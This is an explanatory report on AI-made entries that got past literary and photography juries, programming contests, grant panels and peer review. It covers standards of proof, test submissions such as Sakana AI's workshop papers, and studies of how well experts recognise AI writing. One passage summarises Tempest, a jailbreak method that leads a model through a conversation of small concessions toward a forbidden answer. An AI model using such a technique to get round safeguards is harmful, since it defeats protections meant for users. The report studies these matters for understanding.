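# How contests, journals and juried institutions have handled undetected AI submissions

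## How judged selection works and when a case counts as proven

An undetected AI submission is work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced, wholly or partly, and that passed a stage of selection whose judges did not know how it was made. Since 2022 such work has got past literary and photography juries, online programming contests, grant panels and peer review. Some institutions ban AI, some allow it if entrants declare it, and some had no rule on it when the work came in, so not every entrant broke a rule.

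### The path of an entry

In a literary prize, a group of readers narrows the entries and a small jury chooses from what remains. Under the Bristol Short Story Prize's *Rules* for 2026, readers pick a longlist of 30 stories, from which a judging panel chooses 15 for an anthology and three for prizes. Larger competitions add rounds. In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), which draws close to 8,000 entries a year, a longlist of 200 is cut to about 25 stories, then five regional winners, then one overall winner. The Bristol judges see only a finished, anonymous text of at most 4,000 words, with no information about how it was written. Anonymity protects unknown writers from favouritism, but it also prevents judges from comparing a story with the writer's earlier work, which might make them suspicious. Bristol's rules disqualify entries that AI generated or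 co-created, but they describe no check for it, so the jury relies on the entrant's word.

World Press Photo, a large annual photojournalism contest, tells jurors more about the entries as the rounds go on, according to its *Judging process*. In the first round, jurors see only the pictures. In the second, they learn the photographer's nationality, base and gender and read a short caption. Later they get longer captions and an account of why the photographer made the work and who paid for it. The name stays hidden until the end. In 2026 the juries chose 42 winners from 57,376 photographs, according to the contest's *Jury perspectives*. The organisers do not expect jurors to spot a manipulated picture by eye, which is difficult according to their *Why manipulation matters*. Instead, under the contest's *Verification process*, entrants still in contention must hand over the file as the camera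 recorded it.

A research paper sent to a journal goes first to an editor, who can refuse it outright (a desk rejection) or send it to reviewers, experts who write reports and recommend a verdict. The editor then decides. Large computer science conferences follow the same process on a fixed calendar, with committees in place of the editor. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), one of the largest, organisers first removed papers that broke the submission rules. According to AAAI (2025), papers with negative enough reviews in the first phase were then rejected without a reply from their authors. The remaining papers got additional reviewers, who could see the earlier reviews only after submitting their own. The authors then responded, the committee discussed the papers, and senior members made the final decisions. Review was double-blind,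 so neither authors nor reviewers knew who the others were.

Those reviewers see an argument and a report of results. For its 2027 conference, AAAI allows seven pages of main content. Authors may attach code and data, but reviewers need not open them. Reviewers therefore largely have to trust that the experiments took place as described, that the reported numbers are accurate, and that AI played only the part the authors say it did. AAAI lets authors use generative AI "judiciously" and holds them responsible for everything they submit. Some journals ask for more. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026), the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham describes submitting to the *Journal of Econometrics*, which requires authors to state which AI tool they used and why. Even with that statement, reviewers have only the authors' account of how AI was used.

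Programming contests use a server instead of a jury. Contestants write a program to solve a set problem and upload the code, which the server runs on prepared inputs. The *ACM competition rules* of Russia's Far Eastern Federal University give every contestant the same tests, which run in order until the program passes them all or fails one. Codeforces, a popular contest website, tests in stages. During the contest, the server applies only a small set of "pretests", according to the site's rules by its founder, Mike Mirzayanov. Contestants who have locked in their own solution can then read those of rivals in the same group and try to break them with a new input, which Codeforces calls hacking. After the contest, the server runs every solution again on the full set of tests plus the successful hacks, as users explain on NotStack's blog. These tests check correctness thoroughly, but they don't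 show whether the account holder wrote the code.

Grant panels have the least to check, because the work does not exist yet. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, a panel of scientists reviews each application and an advisory council then reviews it again, according to *Let's Look at NIH Peer Review*. Reviewers send in preliminary scores before the panel meets, and those scores often determine which proposals the panel discusses, according to the University of Arizona's guide for applicants. After the discussion the members score again, and the mean of their scores, multiplied by ten, becomes the application's overall score. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers rate the importance of the research and the rigour and feasibility of its methods from 1 to 9, and judge whether the team has enough expertise and resources.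 Reviewers know who the applicants are but cannot tell from the proposal whether the applicants thought of the project or wrote the text.

### The load on reviewers

Judges also take things on trust because they have little time, and AAAI-26, where submissions about doubled in a year, shows how quickly the pressure has grown. AAAI's *Vol. 40 No. 47* (2026), part of the conference proceedings, reports that the main track received nearly 29,000 papers and that roughly 23,000 remained after the check against submission rules, nearly twice the number reviewed the year before. Other counts differ depending on when they were taken. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 30,000 initial submissions, against about 15,000 for 2025. Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview*, an outside tally, gives 12,957 for 2025, which would make the AAAI-26 total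 1.8 times as large after the rules check or 2.2 times as large before it.

AAAI responded to the growth in submissions by expanding its committee to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's size. Since the committee grew faster than submissions, the average number of papers per member should have fallen. Biswas and colleagues point to other sources of strain, namely shorter timelines and the need to draw on a wider pool of possibly less experienced reviewers. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. AAAI-26 reviewers had about six weeks between the paper deadline in early August 2025 and the first rejections on 15 September.

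For the first phase of AAAI-26, the organisers matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers and assigned three ordinary committee members to each paper, which required about 67,000 reviews (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*). *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports a lower minimum of two human reviews per paper. A volunteer on that schedule can read a paper closely but would struggle to rerun its code or look up each reference.

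Submission counts alone cannot show that AI-written papers account for the whole increase. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham estimated that AI writing had reached between 25 and 50% of working papers by summer 2026, but found that growth in submissions was uneven across outlets and less dramatic than the working-paper numbers. In machine learning, at least, submissions are still rising. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations at 60,000, though this figure comes from a social media post, not an official count.

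### Quality, soundness and origin

Selection ends in a single decision to accept or reject, but people outside the process tend to read three judgements into it. The first is about quality, or whether the work is moving, original, important and clear. The second is about soundness, or whether its claims, code, data and references are correct. The third is about origin, or who or what produced it. Settling one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, a language model may write a correct program, and a scientist can invent data without using any software.

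Each institution was designed to address only some of these questions. A fiction jury judges quality and rarely has to consider soundness. AAAI's reviewers score significance, novelty, soundness, relevance and clarity, but not origin. NIH panels assess whether applicants are competent to do the research, but not whether they wrote the application. In a programming contest, tests check soundness, and organizers then rank entrants by treating a correct program as evidence of its owner's skill. That inference fails if a model wrote the program, even though the program works. World Press Photo is unusual in keeping the questions apart, with a jury to judge the pictures and a separate inspection of camera files.

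This distinction helps identify what went wrong in a given case. A jury that gives a prize to an AI-made story may have judged the prose correctly but wrongly inferred a human author. Reviewers who accept a paper with non-existent references have missed a fault of soundness, which would still be a fault if a person had made the references up. AAAI's policy for 2027 follows this logic by permitting AI assistance and punishing non-existent references. Faults of soundness can be clues to origin, because language models sometimes produce plausible references to papers that nobody wrote. They are only clues, since careless humans also get references wrong.

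### Four standards of proof

A finished work alone is seldom proof of how it was made. Outsiders usually rely on the entrant's own account, an inquiry, or a reader's hunch. These sources deserve different degrees of belief, and a list that mixes them would present rumours as failures of judging. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a catalogue on James Yu's website, sorts literary cases in a similar way and provides examples.

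A case is *admitted* when the entrant has said they used AI. A Japanese web novel won the grand prize at the 2025 AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards. Its author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of it, and the publisher cancelled the print edition. An admission is good evidence that AI played some part, but the entrant may be vague about how much. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 with *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT and later put it at about one page in 143, or 0.7%.

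A case is *established* when the organiser or publisher investigated and found that the entrant had used AI. In 2024 the organisers of a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore recalled their list of eight winners after concluding that AI had generated three of the winning entries. The strength of such a finding depends on the investigation behind it. The Singapore review relied partly on commercial AI-text detectors, which estimate from the words alone whether a language model produced a text. These detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing, and AI writing for human writing.

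A case is *alleged* when it rests on readers' suspicions or a detector score and the institution has made no finding. The winning story of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing was an alleged case as of 21 October 2026. A detector had flagged almost all of it, its author denied using AI, and the prize had opened a review but not announced a result.

A case is *cleared* when the institution has investigated and upheld the entrant's authorship. The Commonwealth Foundation did this for all its 2026 regional winners after interviews and a look at their drafts. Farook (2026) announced the decision in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. Clearance is a finding about a person as well as a text, and anyone who repeats the original accusation without mentioning the clearance misstates the record. A cleared winner also can't be used as an example of a jury missing AI work, however many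 readers thought the work was AI-generated.

None of the four labels guarantees the truth. An entrant may exaggerate how much of the work AI did to make a point, and an inquiry may wrongly confirm or rule out AI use. The labels describe how people learned about the AI use, and a case can move from one label to another as evidence arrives.

### Why known cases give no miss rate

Even a perfectly sorted list of public cases cannot show the miss rate, which is the share of AI-made entries that judges did not recognise as AI-made. Calculating it requires the total number of AI-made entries and the number the judges recognised, and public cases don't give either number.

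A hypothetical contest bans AI, receives 1,000 entries and gives 50 awards. AI made 100 of the entries, and 10 of those win even though the judges reject any they recognise as AI-made. Two of the 10 are later publicly identified. The other eight keep their awards, and nobody outside can tell them from the 40 human winners.

The number of exposures is the number of AI-made entries multiplied by the share of them that win and the share of those winners that someone later exposes. Here that is 100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2. Many other combinations give the same result.

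| AI-made entries among 1,000 | AI-made winners | Later exposed | Never exposed | Judges' miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10% to 100% |
| 400 | 40 | 2 | 38 | 10% to 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2% to 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 100% |

The last column is a range because an AI-made entry can lose without being recognised as AI-made. In the original example, 90 AI-made entries lost. If the judges recognised all 90, they missed only the 10 winners, a miss rate of 10%. If they recognised none and rejected the 90 because they were dull, the miss rate was 100%. Calculating the exact rate therefore requires the judges' reasons for each rejection, as well as a full count of AI-made entries and winners.

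The exposed cases are also unrepresentative. Winning work gets many more readers than losing work, and famous prizes get more than obscure ones. Some entrants use AI in order to announce it afterwards, and others leave clumsy traces. A careful entrant who says nothing is the least likely to be exposed, so known cases probably make AI work look easier to recognise than it is. A rise in cases from one year to the next is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more AI-made entries, better ones, or readers who have started looking.

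To measure how often AI work goes undetected, someone has to know the origin of every work beforehand, as a researcher does when mixing human and machine texts and asking judges to tell them apart. A single admitted or well-established case can still prove that AI work got past a particular check at least once, and its details can show how.

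## AI work entered to test the judges

Some people have entered AI work in contests or submitted it to journals to find out whether the judges would accept it, then revealed its origin. These cases are unusually informative because the record often includes who knew about the test, what the judges were told beforehand and how the entry scored. The best-known early tests took place in photography and fiction contests. Scientists and AI companies ran similar tests on peer review in 2024 and 2025.

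### Two pictures and a story

The German artist Boris Eldagsen won the Creative category of the Open competition at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. His picture, *The Electrician*, looks like a 1940s portrait of two women, but he made it with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. In PetaPixel's *Artist Refuses Prize After His AI Image Wins at Top Photo Contest* (2023), he describes reworking each image in the series 20 to 40 times by replacing areas and extending the borders.

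In Foster's interview *Boris Eldagsen* (2023), Eldagsen said he had checked that the rules did not exclude AI images, then entered without mentioning how he had made his. He entered three competitions and was a finalist in all of them, although his earlier entries of real photographs had never made a shortlist. A single judge, the art director Eric Schlosser, chose the winners of Sony's Open competition. In January the organisers asked Eldagsen for links to his website and Instagram account, which he said would have made the image's origin obvious to anyone who looked.

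The organisers learned that the picture was AI-generated before they announced the result. Eldagsen said in Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023) that they told him he had been selected in mid-February. He immediately explained how he had made the picture and suggested that they either disqualify him or hold a public discussion alongside the award. By his account to Foster, they replied four days later that he could keep the award, but did not address his suggestion of a discussion. They announced the winners on 14 March. On 13 April he walked on stage uninvited at the London ceremony and refused the prize, saying that AI images and photographs should not compete with each other. The organisers then removed his picture from their website and exhibition.

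The two sides dispute who misled whom. The World Photography Organisation, which runs the awards, said it had known about the AI and had considered the picture eligible for a category that welcomes experimental methods. Seymour (2023) reported in *The camera never lies?* that the organisation also accused Eldagsen of trying to mislead it. In a reply quoted by The National (2023), Eldagsen said he had explained everything to an assistant, but the press office seemed surprised by questions about the picture after the announcement.

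Only Schlosser's choice can count as a test of judging, and even that is uncertain because Eldagsen said he did not know what information the jury had. The decision to let him keep the award came after he had told the organisers about the AI, so it concerned what the category allowed and was not a failure to notice AI.

In the second case, from China, a judge helped set up the test. Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used AI to write *The Land of Machine Memories*, which won second prize in a 2023 science fiction competition in Jiangsu province. According to press reports collected in Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023), Shen needed about three hours and 66 prompts to produce a draft of more than 40,000 Chinese characters, and submitted an excerpt of nearly 6,000. The judge, Fu Changyi, had encouraged Shen to enter, and did not tell the other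 judges about the AI because he wanted to see how they would rate the story.

Second prize was less of a distinction than it sounds, because about a fifth of the nearly 200 entries did at least as well as Shen's. The contest awarded 6 grand prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes, so about a third of the entries won something. Shen also planned the story and closely guided the model that wrote it. A commenter on Language Log who looked at the prompts noted that many of them told the model to write the next paragraph in strict accordance with an outline.

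The photographer Miles Astray reversed the test in 2024 by entering a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, whose jurors included staff of Christie's, Getty Images and the *New York Times*. The photograph shows a flamingo scratching its belly with its head hidden, and it resembles the anatomical mistakes of image generators. Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won* reported that the picture took third place and won the public vote. Astray then told the organisers it was real. They disqualified it and gave third place to another entry, but said they agreed with his message.

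Astray's case involved no undetected AI work, but it suggests that judges elsewhere may miss AI work partly because they assume an entry belongs in the category where they find it. Schlosser was judging a photography contest and Astray's jurors an AI contest, so neither had much reason to question what kind of picture they had. Two cases are too few to establish this. Astray had also picked a photograph that looked artificial, so his result doesn't show how often jurors would mistake an ordinary photograph for an AI image.

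### Sakana AI's three workshop papers

The most thoroughly documented test took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and university researchers submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which focuses on negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with their own reviewers and usually a lower bar for acceptance.

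*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system produced the papers. Language models first propose research ideas and search a database of publications to see whether anyone has already tried them. For each idea, a model plans an experiment and writes the code, which the system then runs. If the code crashes, the system records the error and may try to fix the code later. If it works, a model that reads images checks the resulting graphs for faults such as missing labels.

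The system makes many such attempts in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising ones to develop further. This search has four stages, in which the system builds a working prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, it repeats the best experiments with different random starting values to see how much the results vary. Finally, it writes the paper and revises it to fit the page limit.

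Nobody edited the code, results or text of the submitted papers, but the researchers chose which papers to submit. The system generated about 40 ideas in two batches, and the researchers changed its instructions before the second batch to favour practical applications. They chose three ideas, ran the whole process several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each.

Sakana AI's first announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), described the human role as supplying a broad topic and picking three papers. A later article by the same team, Lu, Lu and colleagues' *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), says that the researchers filtered the outputs by hand at each stage, considering, among other things, whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The reviewers therefore saw only papers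 that experts had already screened.

ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers learned in advance that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The warning made this a harder test than Shen's or Eldagsen's because it gave reviewers a reason to look for signs of AI, but the option to decline may have removed the reviewers most hostile to AI papers.

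Two of the three papers scored too low for acceptance. The third received 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, averaging 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. It tested, on arithmetic expressions, whether adding a certain penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made learning worse. This negative result suited the workshop's theme, and the reviewers liked the paper's clear account of it.

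Two of the three reviewers agreed to let the team publish their reviews. The one who gave the 7 reported being fairly confident. The other gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the review form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither reviewer suggested that AI might have written it.

The team had arranged beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, because researchers had not yet agreed on rules for publishing AI-written work. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, the final step in which they weigh the reviews and make a decision, so the paper passed its reviewers but was never formally accepted. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected it at the meta-review. Lu and colleagues later reported that the organisers thought they would most likely have accepted it.

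Yamada and colleagues also examined the paper and its code themselves, and found faults that neither published review mentions:

- About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so a network could score well partly by remembering examples. This is a serious flaw in a study of how networks handle new ones.
- One caption misinterpreted its graph, and another graph contradicted the paper's claims about which kind of network performed better.
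- The paper credited the LSTM, the type of network it studied, to a 2016 textbook instead of to its inventors.
- The description of the penalty was misleading. Readers could think that it applied to the network's hidden states, its running memory of what it has processed, when the code applied it to the numerical representations of the inputs.

The reviewer who gave the 7 recommended the paper with fair confidence but misunderstood its central experiment, making the mistake described in the last item by summarising the method as a penalty on the hidden state. A close reader could have caught the faulty caption and the contradictory graph from the manuscript alone, but the team found the data overlap only when it examined the code. Despite these faults, Yamada and colleagues considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for a workshop. They judged none of the three papers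 good enough for the main conference.

Lu and colleagues' article, published in *Nature* in March 2026, is the researchers' own description of their system, so its publication does not show that an AI-written paper can pass review at *Nature*. The team also had an automated reviewer score papers that the system produced with successive language models, and the scores rose with newer models.

Outside experts were not very impressed by the workshop result, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop with such a high acceptance rate. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, called the papers "okay but not great". The system was more notable for how little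 money and time it needed, which Clune estimated at around $140 and 15 hours per paper.

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make the strain on peer review much worse. Sui said the main conference bans purely AI-written papers and requires authors to state how they used AI, but conceded that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect it.

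### A main conference paper and an invented scan

Other companies reported similar results around the same time. R&D World (2025) noted that the Autoscience Institute had announced ICLR workshop acceptances for its system, Carl, before Sakana AI's announcement. Sakana AI pointed out that an ICLR track for very short papers had accepted another group's partly AI-written papers even though their reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection. That track aims to be inclusive, so acceptance there is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

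In 2025 Intology, another AI company, got a paper by its research system, Zochi, into a more prestigious venue, the main proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. *Tempest* presents an automated way to jailbreak language models, that is, to get them to give answers their developers trained them to refuse. The method leads a model through a conversation in which small concessions add up to a forbidden answer, and it explores many versions of the conversation at once.

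According to Intology, people supplied only the general topic, and Zochi chose the research direction, devised the method, ran the experiments and wrote most of the text. The company's staff made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors. They also checked the results and code before submission and wrote the replies to reviewers. An ICLR workshop had already accepted an earlier version of the paper.

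This help matters because it covers some of the weak points in Sakana AI's paper, such as faulty code and wrong citations. People also answered the reviewers, which requires understanding the work and defending it. It is unclear what ACL's reviewers knew about the paper's origin. The result is good evidence that a largely AI-made paper can meet the standard of a selective conference with expert checking, but weaker evidence that an AI system could do so alone.

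To test peer review in radiology, Giuseppe Palma and Sirio Cocozza made up a technique called magnetic resonance audiometry and had an AI model write a technical report on it, with equations, references and figures. Palma (2024) reports in *Of editorial processes, AI models, and medical literature* that they sent the manuscript to an international peer-reviewed journal, which asked for only minor changes after the first round of review.

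Some descriptions of the experiment go further than this result. The European Society of Radiology's *AI can generate a scientific paper from scratch*, a commentary on the experiment, lists among its key points that the report "passed peer-review". A journal that requests minor changes is usually close to accepting a paper, but has not accepted it. Cocozza, the commentary's named author, reveals at the end that ChatGPT wrote all of it.

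The radiology test exposed a different weakness from the contests. A jury that likes an AI-written story may still be right about the story, but these reviewers were wrong about the science, because the technique did not exist. They would have been just as wrong if a person had written the manuscript. AI reduced the effort needed to produce a convincing fake, but the experiment cannot show whether it also made the reviewers easier to fool, because Palma and Cocozza did not submit a human-written hoax for comparison.

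### What a few chosen entries can prove

An acceptance is more impressive at a venue that rejects most submissions. ACL accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main proceedings of its 2025 meeting (ACL, 2025). Lu and colleagues report that the ICLR workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of three entries would succeed, 1 − (1 − *a*)³, assuming that each succeeds independently at the venue's average rate, *a*.

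| Result | Share of entries that achieved it | Chance of at least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the ICLR 2025 workshop | 70% | 97% |
| Accepted at the ICLR 2025 main conference | 32% | 69% |
| Any prize in the Jiangsu contest | about 33% | about 70% |
| Second prize or better in the Jiangsu contest | about 20% | about 50% |
| Accepted for ACL 2025 main proceedings | about 20% | about 50% |

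If someone had sent three ordinary human papers to the workshop, at least one would almost certainly have been accepted, which supports Schneider's point. Zochi's acceptance was harder to get, although people had checked and polished that paper.

Chance also affects individual decisions. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, which measured how well human reviewers agreed on whether to accept papers. They scored 66%, where guessing would score 50%. Many papers near the borderline, where a score of 6.33 falls, would therefore get different verdicts from different reviewers.

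The tests had so few entries that they show almost nothing about how often AI work would succeed. One of Sakana AI's three papers succeeded. If the three had been a random sample of the system's output, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 1% to 91%, but the researchers had picked the best of a larger set. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it would.

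Picking the best output can make a weak system look strong. Suppose that only one manuscript in 20 is good enough to pass. A batch of 20 then has a 64% chance of containing at least one good enough (1 − 0.95²⁰), and an expert who can recognise it can submit only that one. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, the batch would cost $2,800. A success therefore reflects the judgement of the people choosing as well as the ability of the system. The threat to institutions is still real, because a dishonest author could select manuscripts the same way.

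Nobody knows how many similar tests failed, since people who enter AI work and lose have little reason to announce it. Even a few successes refute the claim that expert review always catches serious errors. But they do not show whether the judges could recognise AI work, which takes a controlled sample to measure. For example, a workshop reviewer could have suspected that AI had written the paper and still given it a 6 for its content.

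## How well experts recognise AI work and find its errors in controlled studies

Researchers can test how well people recognise AI work by giving them texts of known origin, and how well they find errors by giving them answers or papers with known faults. The studies so far suggest that regular use of language models helps people recognise AI writing, while knowledge of the subject does more to help them find errors.

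### Recognising AI articles, exam answers and stories

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked freelancers to label 300 English nonfiction articles as human or AI-written. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-Pro wrote a counterpart to each of these, of similar length and from the same title and subtitle. The articles came in five batches of 60, which grew harder. For one batch the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased, and for the last they told o1-Pro to avoid the signs of AI writing that the freelancers had said they looked for.

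Five of the judges regularly used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an o1-Pro article that they took for human work. The vote was correct on all 150 human articles, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrongly flagging human work as AI-made could still be as high as about 2%.

Individually, the five were less reliable. On average they recognised 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. One judge, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, recognised 17% of the ordinary o1-Pro articles and none of the disguised ones. Another flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Voting helped because the judges noticed different things, such as the names that models kept giving people or unnatural quotations.

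Examiners at the University of Reading did far worse in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) slipped 63 almost unedited GPT-4 scripts into unsupervised online exams for five psychology modules, as they report in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. The markers flagged four scripts (6%) for any kind of misconduct and mentioned AI in only two of them. They flagged none of the 17 essays. On average, the AI scripts earned marks just over half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

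The markers did not know about the study. They had guidance on spotting misconduct, and nearly all knew that students might use AI, but their main task was to grade. The study therefore measured how often busy markers noticed and reported AI work, not how well they could pick it out when asked. It gives no false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the 1,134 real scripts were entirely the students' own work. The 6% figure is also for GPT-4, which is much older than the models students use now.

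Warning people that they may encounter AI can greatly improve how well they recognise it. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviews 30 studies of how well people recognise AI content. In one small study of conversations, participants correctly judged whether their partner was a person or a chatbot 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% if they did not. But a warning is not always enough. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had participants talk to a person and a machine and decide which was which. Participants were no better than chance at choosing the human when the machine was one of three AI systems given suitable instructions.

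The judges of a 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) also knew that entrants might have used AI, because the rules allowed it. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, gives the head judge's account of the short story category. Three literary scholars, one of them also a novelist, read 41 stories without knowing how the students had made them. After choosing the winner, they learned from the entrants' own records that humans had written 16 of the stories, AI had written 4, and 21 were hybrids.

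All three judges felt certain that one story involved a lot of AI, but its author had used none. The four machine-made stories ranked in the middle, and the winning story combined human and AI work. Its author planned the plot around a model's answers, drafted the story in Chinese and English, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to translate it and expand some descriptions.

Park concludes that telling human and machine writing apart is "virtually impossible", but this goes further than the evidence. Park does not report a guess for every story, so readers cannot calculate the panel's accuracy or false positive rate. More than half the entries were hybrids, for which "human" and "AI" would both have been partly right. Most entrants were novices, and the models dated from early 2024. The contest does show that a panel of experts can be unanimously and confidently wrong about a human writer.

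### Familiarity with AI or knowledge of the subject

Russell and colleagues attribute their judges' success to experience with AI writing. Four other freelancers, who did not use language models for writing, judged the first batch of articles. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the judges who regularly used language models.

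How the researchers found their experts also supports the explanation. One of the first five people they tested, who edited AI text every day, was nearly perfect. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well on the same articles. Experience with the particular model seemed to matter less, since three judges who had never used Claude recognised at least 96.7% of its articles. However, people who edit AI text are also practised at editing, so general skill with language could explain part of the difference.

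Professional expertise in the subject often helped little in the studies that Ramos reviewed. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly judged whether AI or a person had written full-length papers in their field 54% of the time. Seventeen members of medical school admissions committees were right about 56% of personal statements. Sixty-three university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and wrongly flagged 36% of human ones.

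Some experts did much better. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two poetry experts both recognised an AI-generated poem. Ramos does not record how much any of these judges used AI, so it is unclear whether familiarity explains the exceptions. The review also calculates uncertainty from the number of judges instead of the number of judgements. By this method, even a perfect score from two judges cannot be distinguished from luck.

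A more recent experiment resembles a grant panel. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a researcher and three AI models each wrote a one-page proposal for each of eight research projects. Four of the study's authors, all faculty members or senior postdoctoral researchers, then judged the 32 anonymous proposals. They recognised 79% of the AI proposals but mistook 28% of the human ones for AI work. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

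The reviewers suspected AI when a proposal looked too clean, had no citations or gave its timetable in round numbers. They did not apply these clues consistently, and one reviewer guessed "AI" partly because they had already guessed "human" twice. ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human proposals, which may have made them look more like AI work. The reviewers rated the quality of the human proposals at 3.52 out of 5 and the AI ones at 3.51. The models that wrote the proposals (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones might be harder to recognise.

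These physicists did better than the surgeons, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether that was because the physicists used AI more. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) provides a further hint. Its 1,054 participants could not tell human from AI writing in news texts, but those who considered themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate. The correlation was a modest 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy, and knowing about fake news is not the same as knowing AI prose. A proper test would give the same papers to surgeons who write with AI and surgeons who do not. For now, familiarity with AI is a plausible explanation with good support from a single small study.

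Even a fairly accurate judge can accuse many innocent people if most entries are human. The table applies the measured rates to an imaginary contest with 1,000 entries, 100 of them made by AI.

| Judges | AI work recognised | Human work flagged | AI entries flagged, of 100 | Human entries flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five regular AI users (Russell and colleagues) | 99.3% | 0% | 99 | 0 |
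| Average regular AI user (Russell and colleagues) | 86.9% | 5.6% | 87 | 50 |
| Average physicist (Liu and colleagues) | 79% | 28% | 79 | 252 |
| Average non-user (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 57 | 465 |

The average physicist would flag about three human entries for every AI one. A single regular user would do much better but would still wrongly accuse 50 people. The five-person vote looks safer, but it has only been tried on short magazine and newspaper articles written by AI models from 2024. Paying five people to read every entry would also be expensive.

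### Trained readers who preferred AI prose

Literary juries judge quality, so it also matters whether they like AI prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked several AI models and writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the writers, and 516 college-educated members of the public, compared unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI passage and chose the better one.

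When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, choosing AI for quality in roughly a quarter of the pairs (odds ratio 0.13). General readers slightly preferred AI. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred AI too, choosing it for quality in 58% of pairs and for closeness to the author's style in 74%. General readers chose it for quality in 70%.

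Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés and other habits that had put trained readers off, and detection software mostly failed to recognise the resulting prose. Russell and colleagues' judges relied heavily on such habits, mentioning word choice in 53% of their explanations, but that study did not include fine-tuned models, so it is uncertain whether even those judges could recognise this kind of prose.

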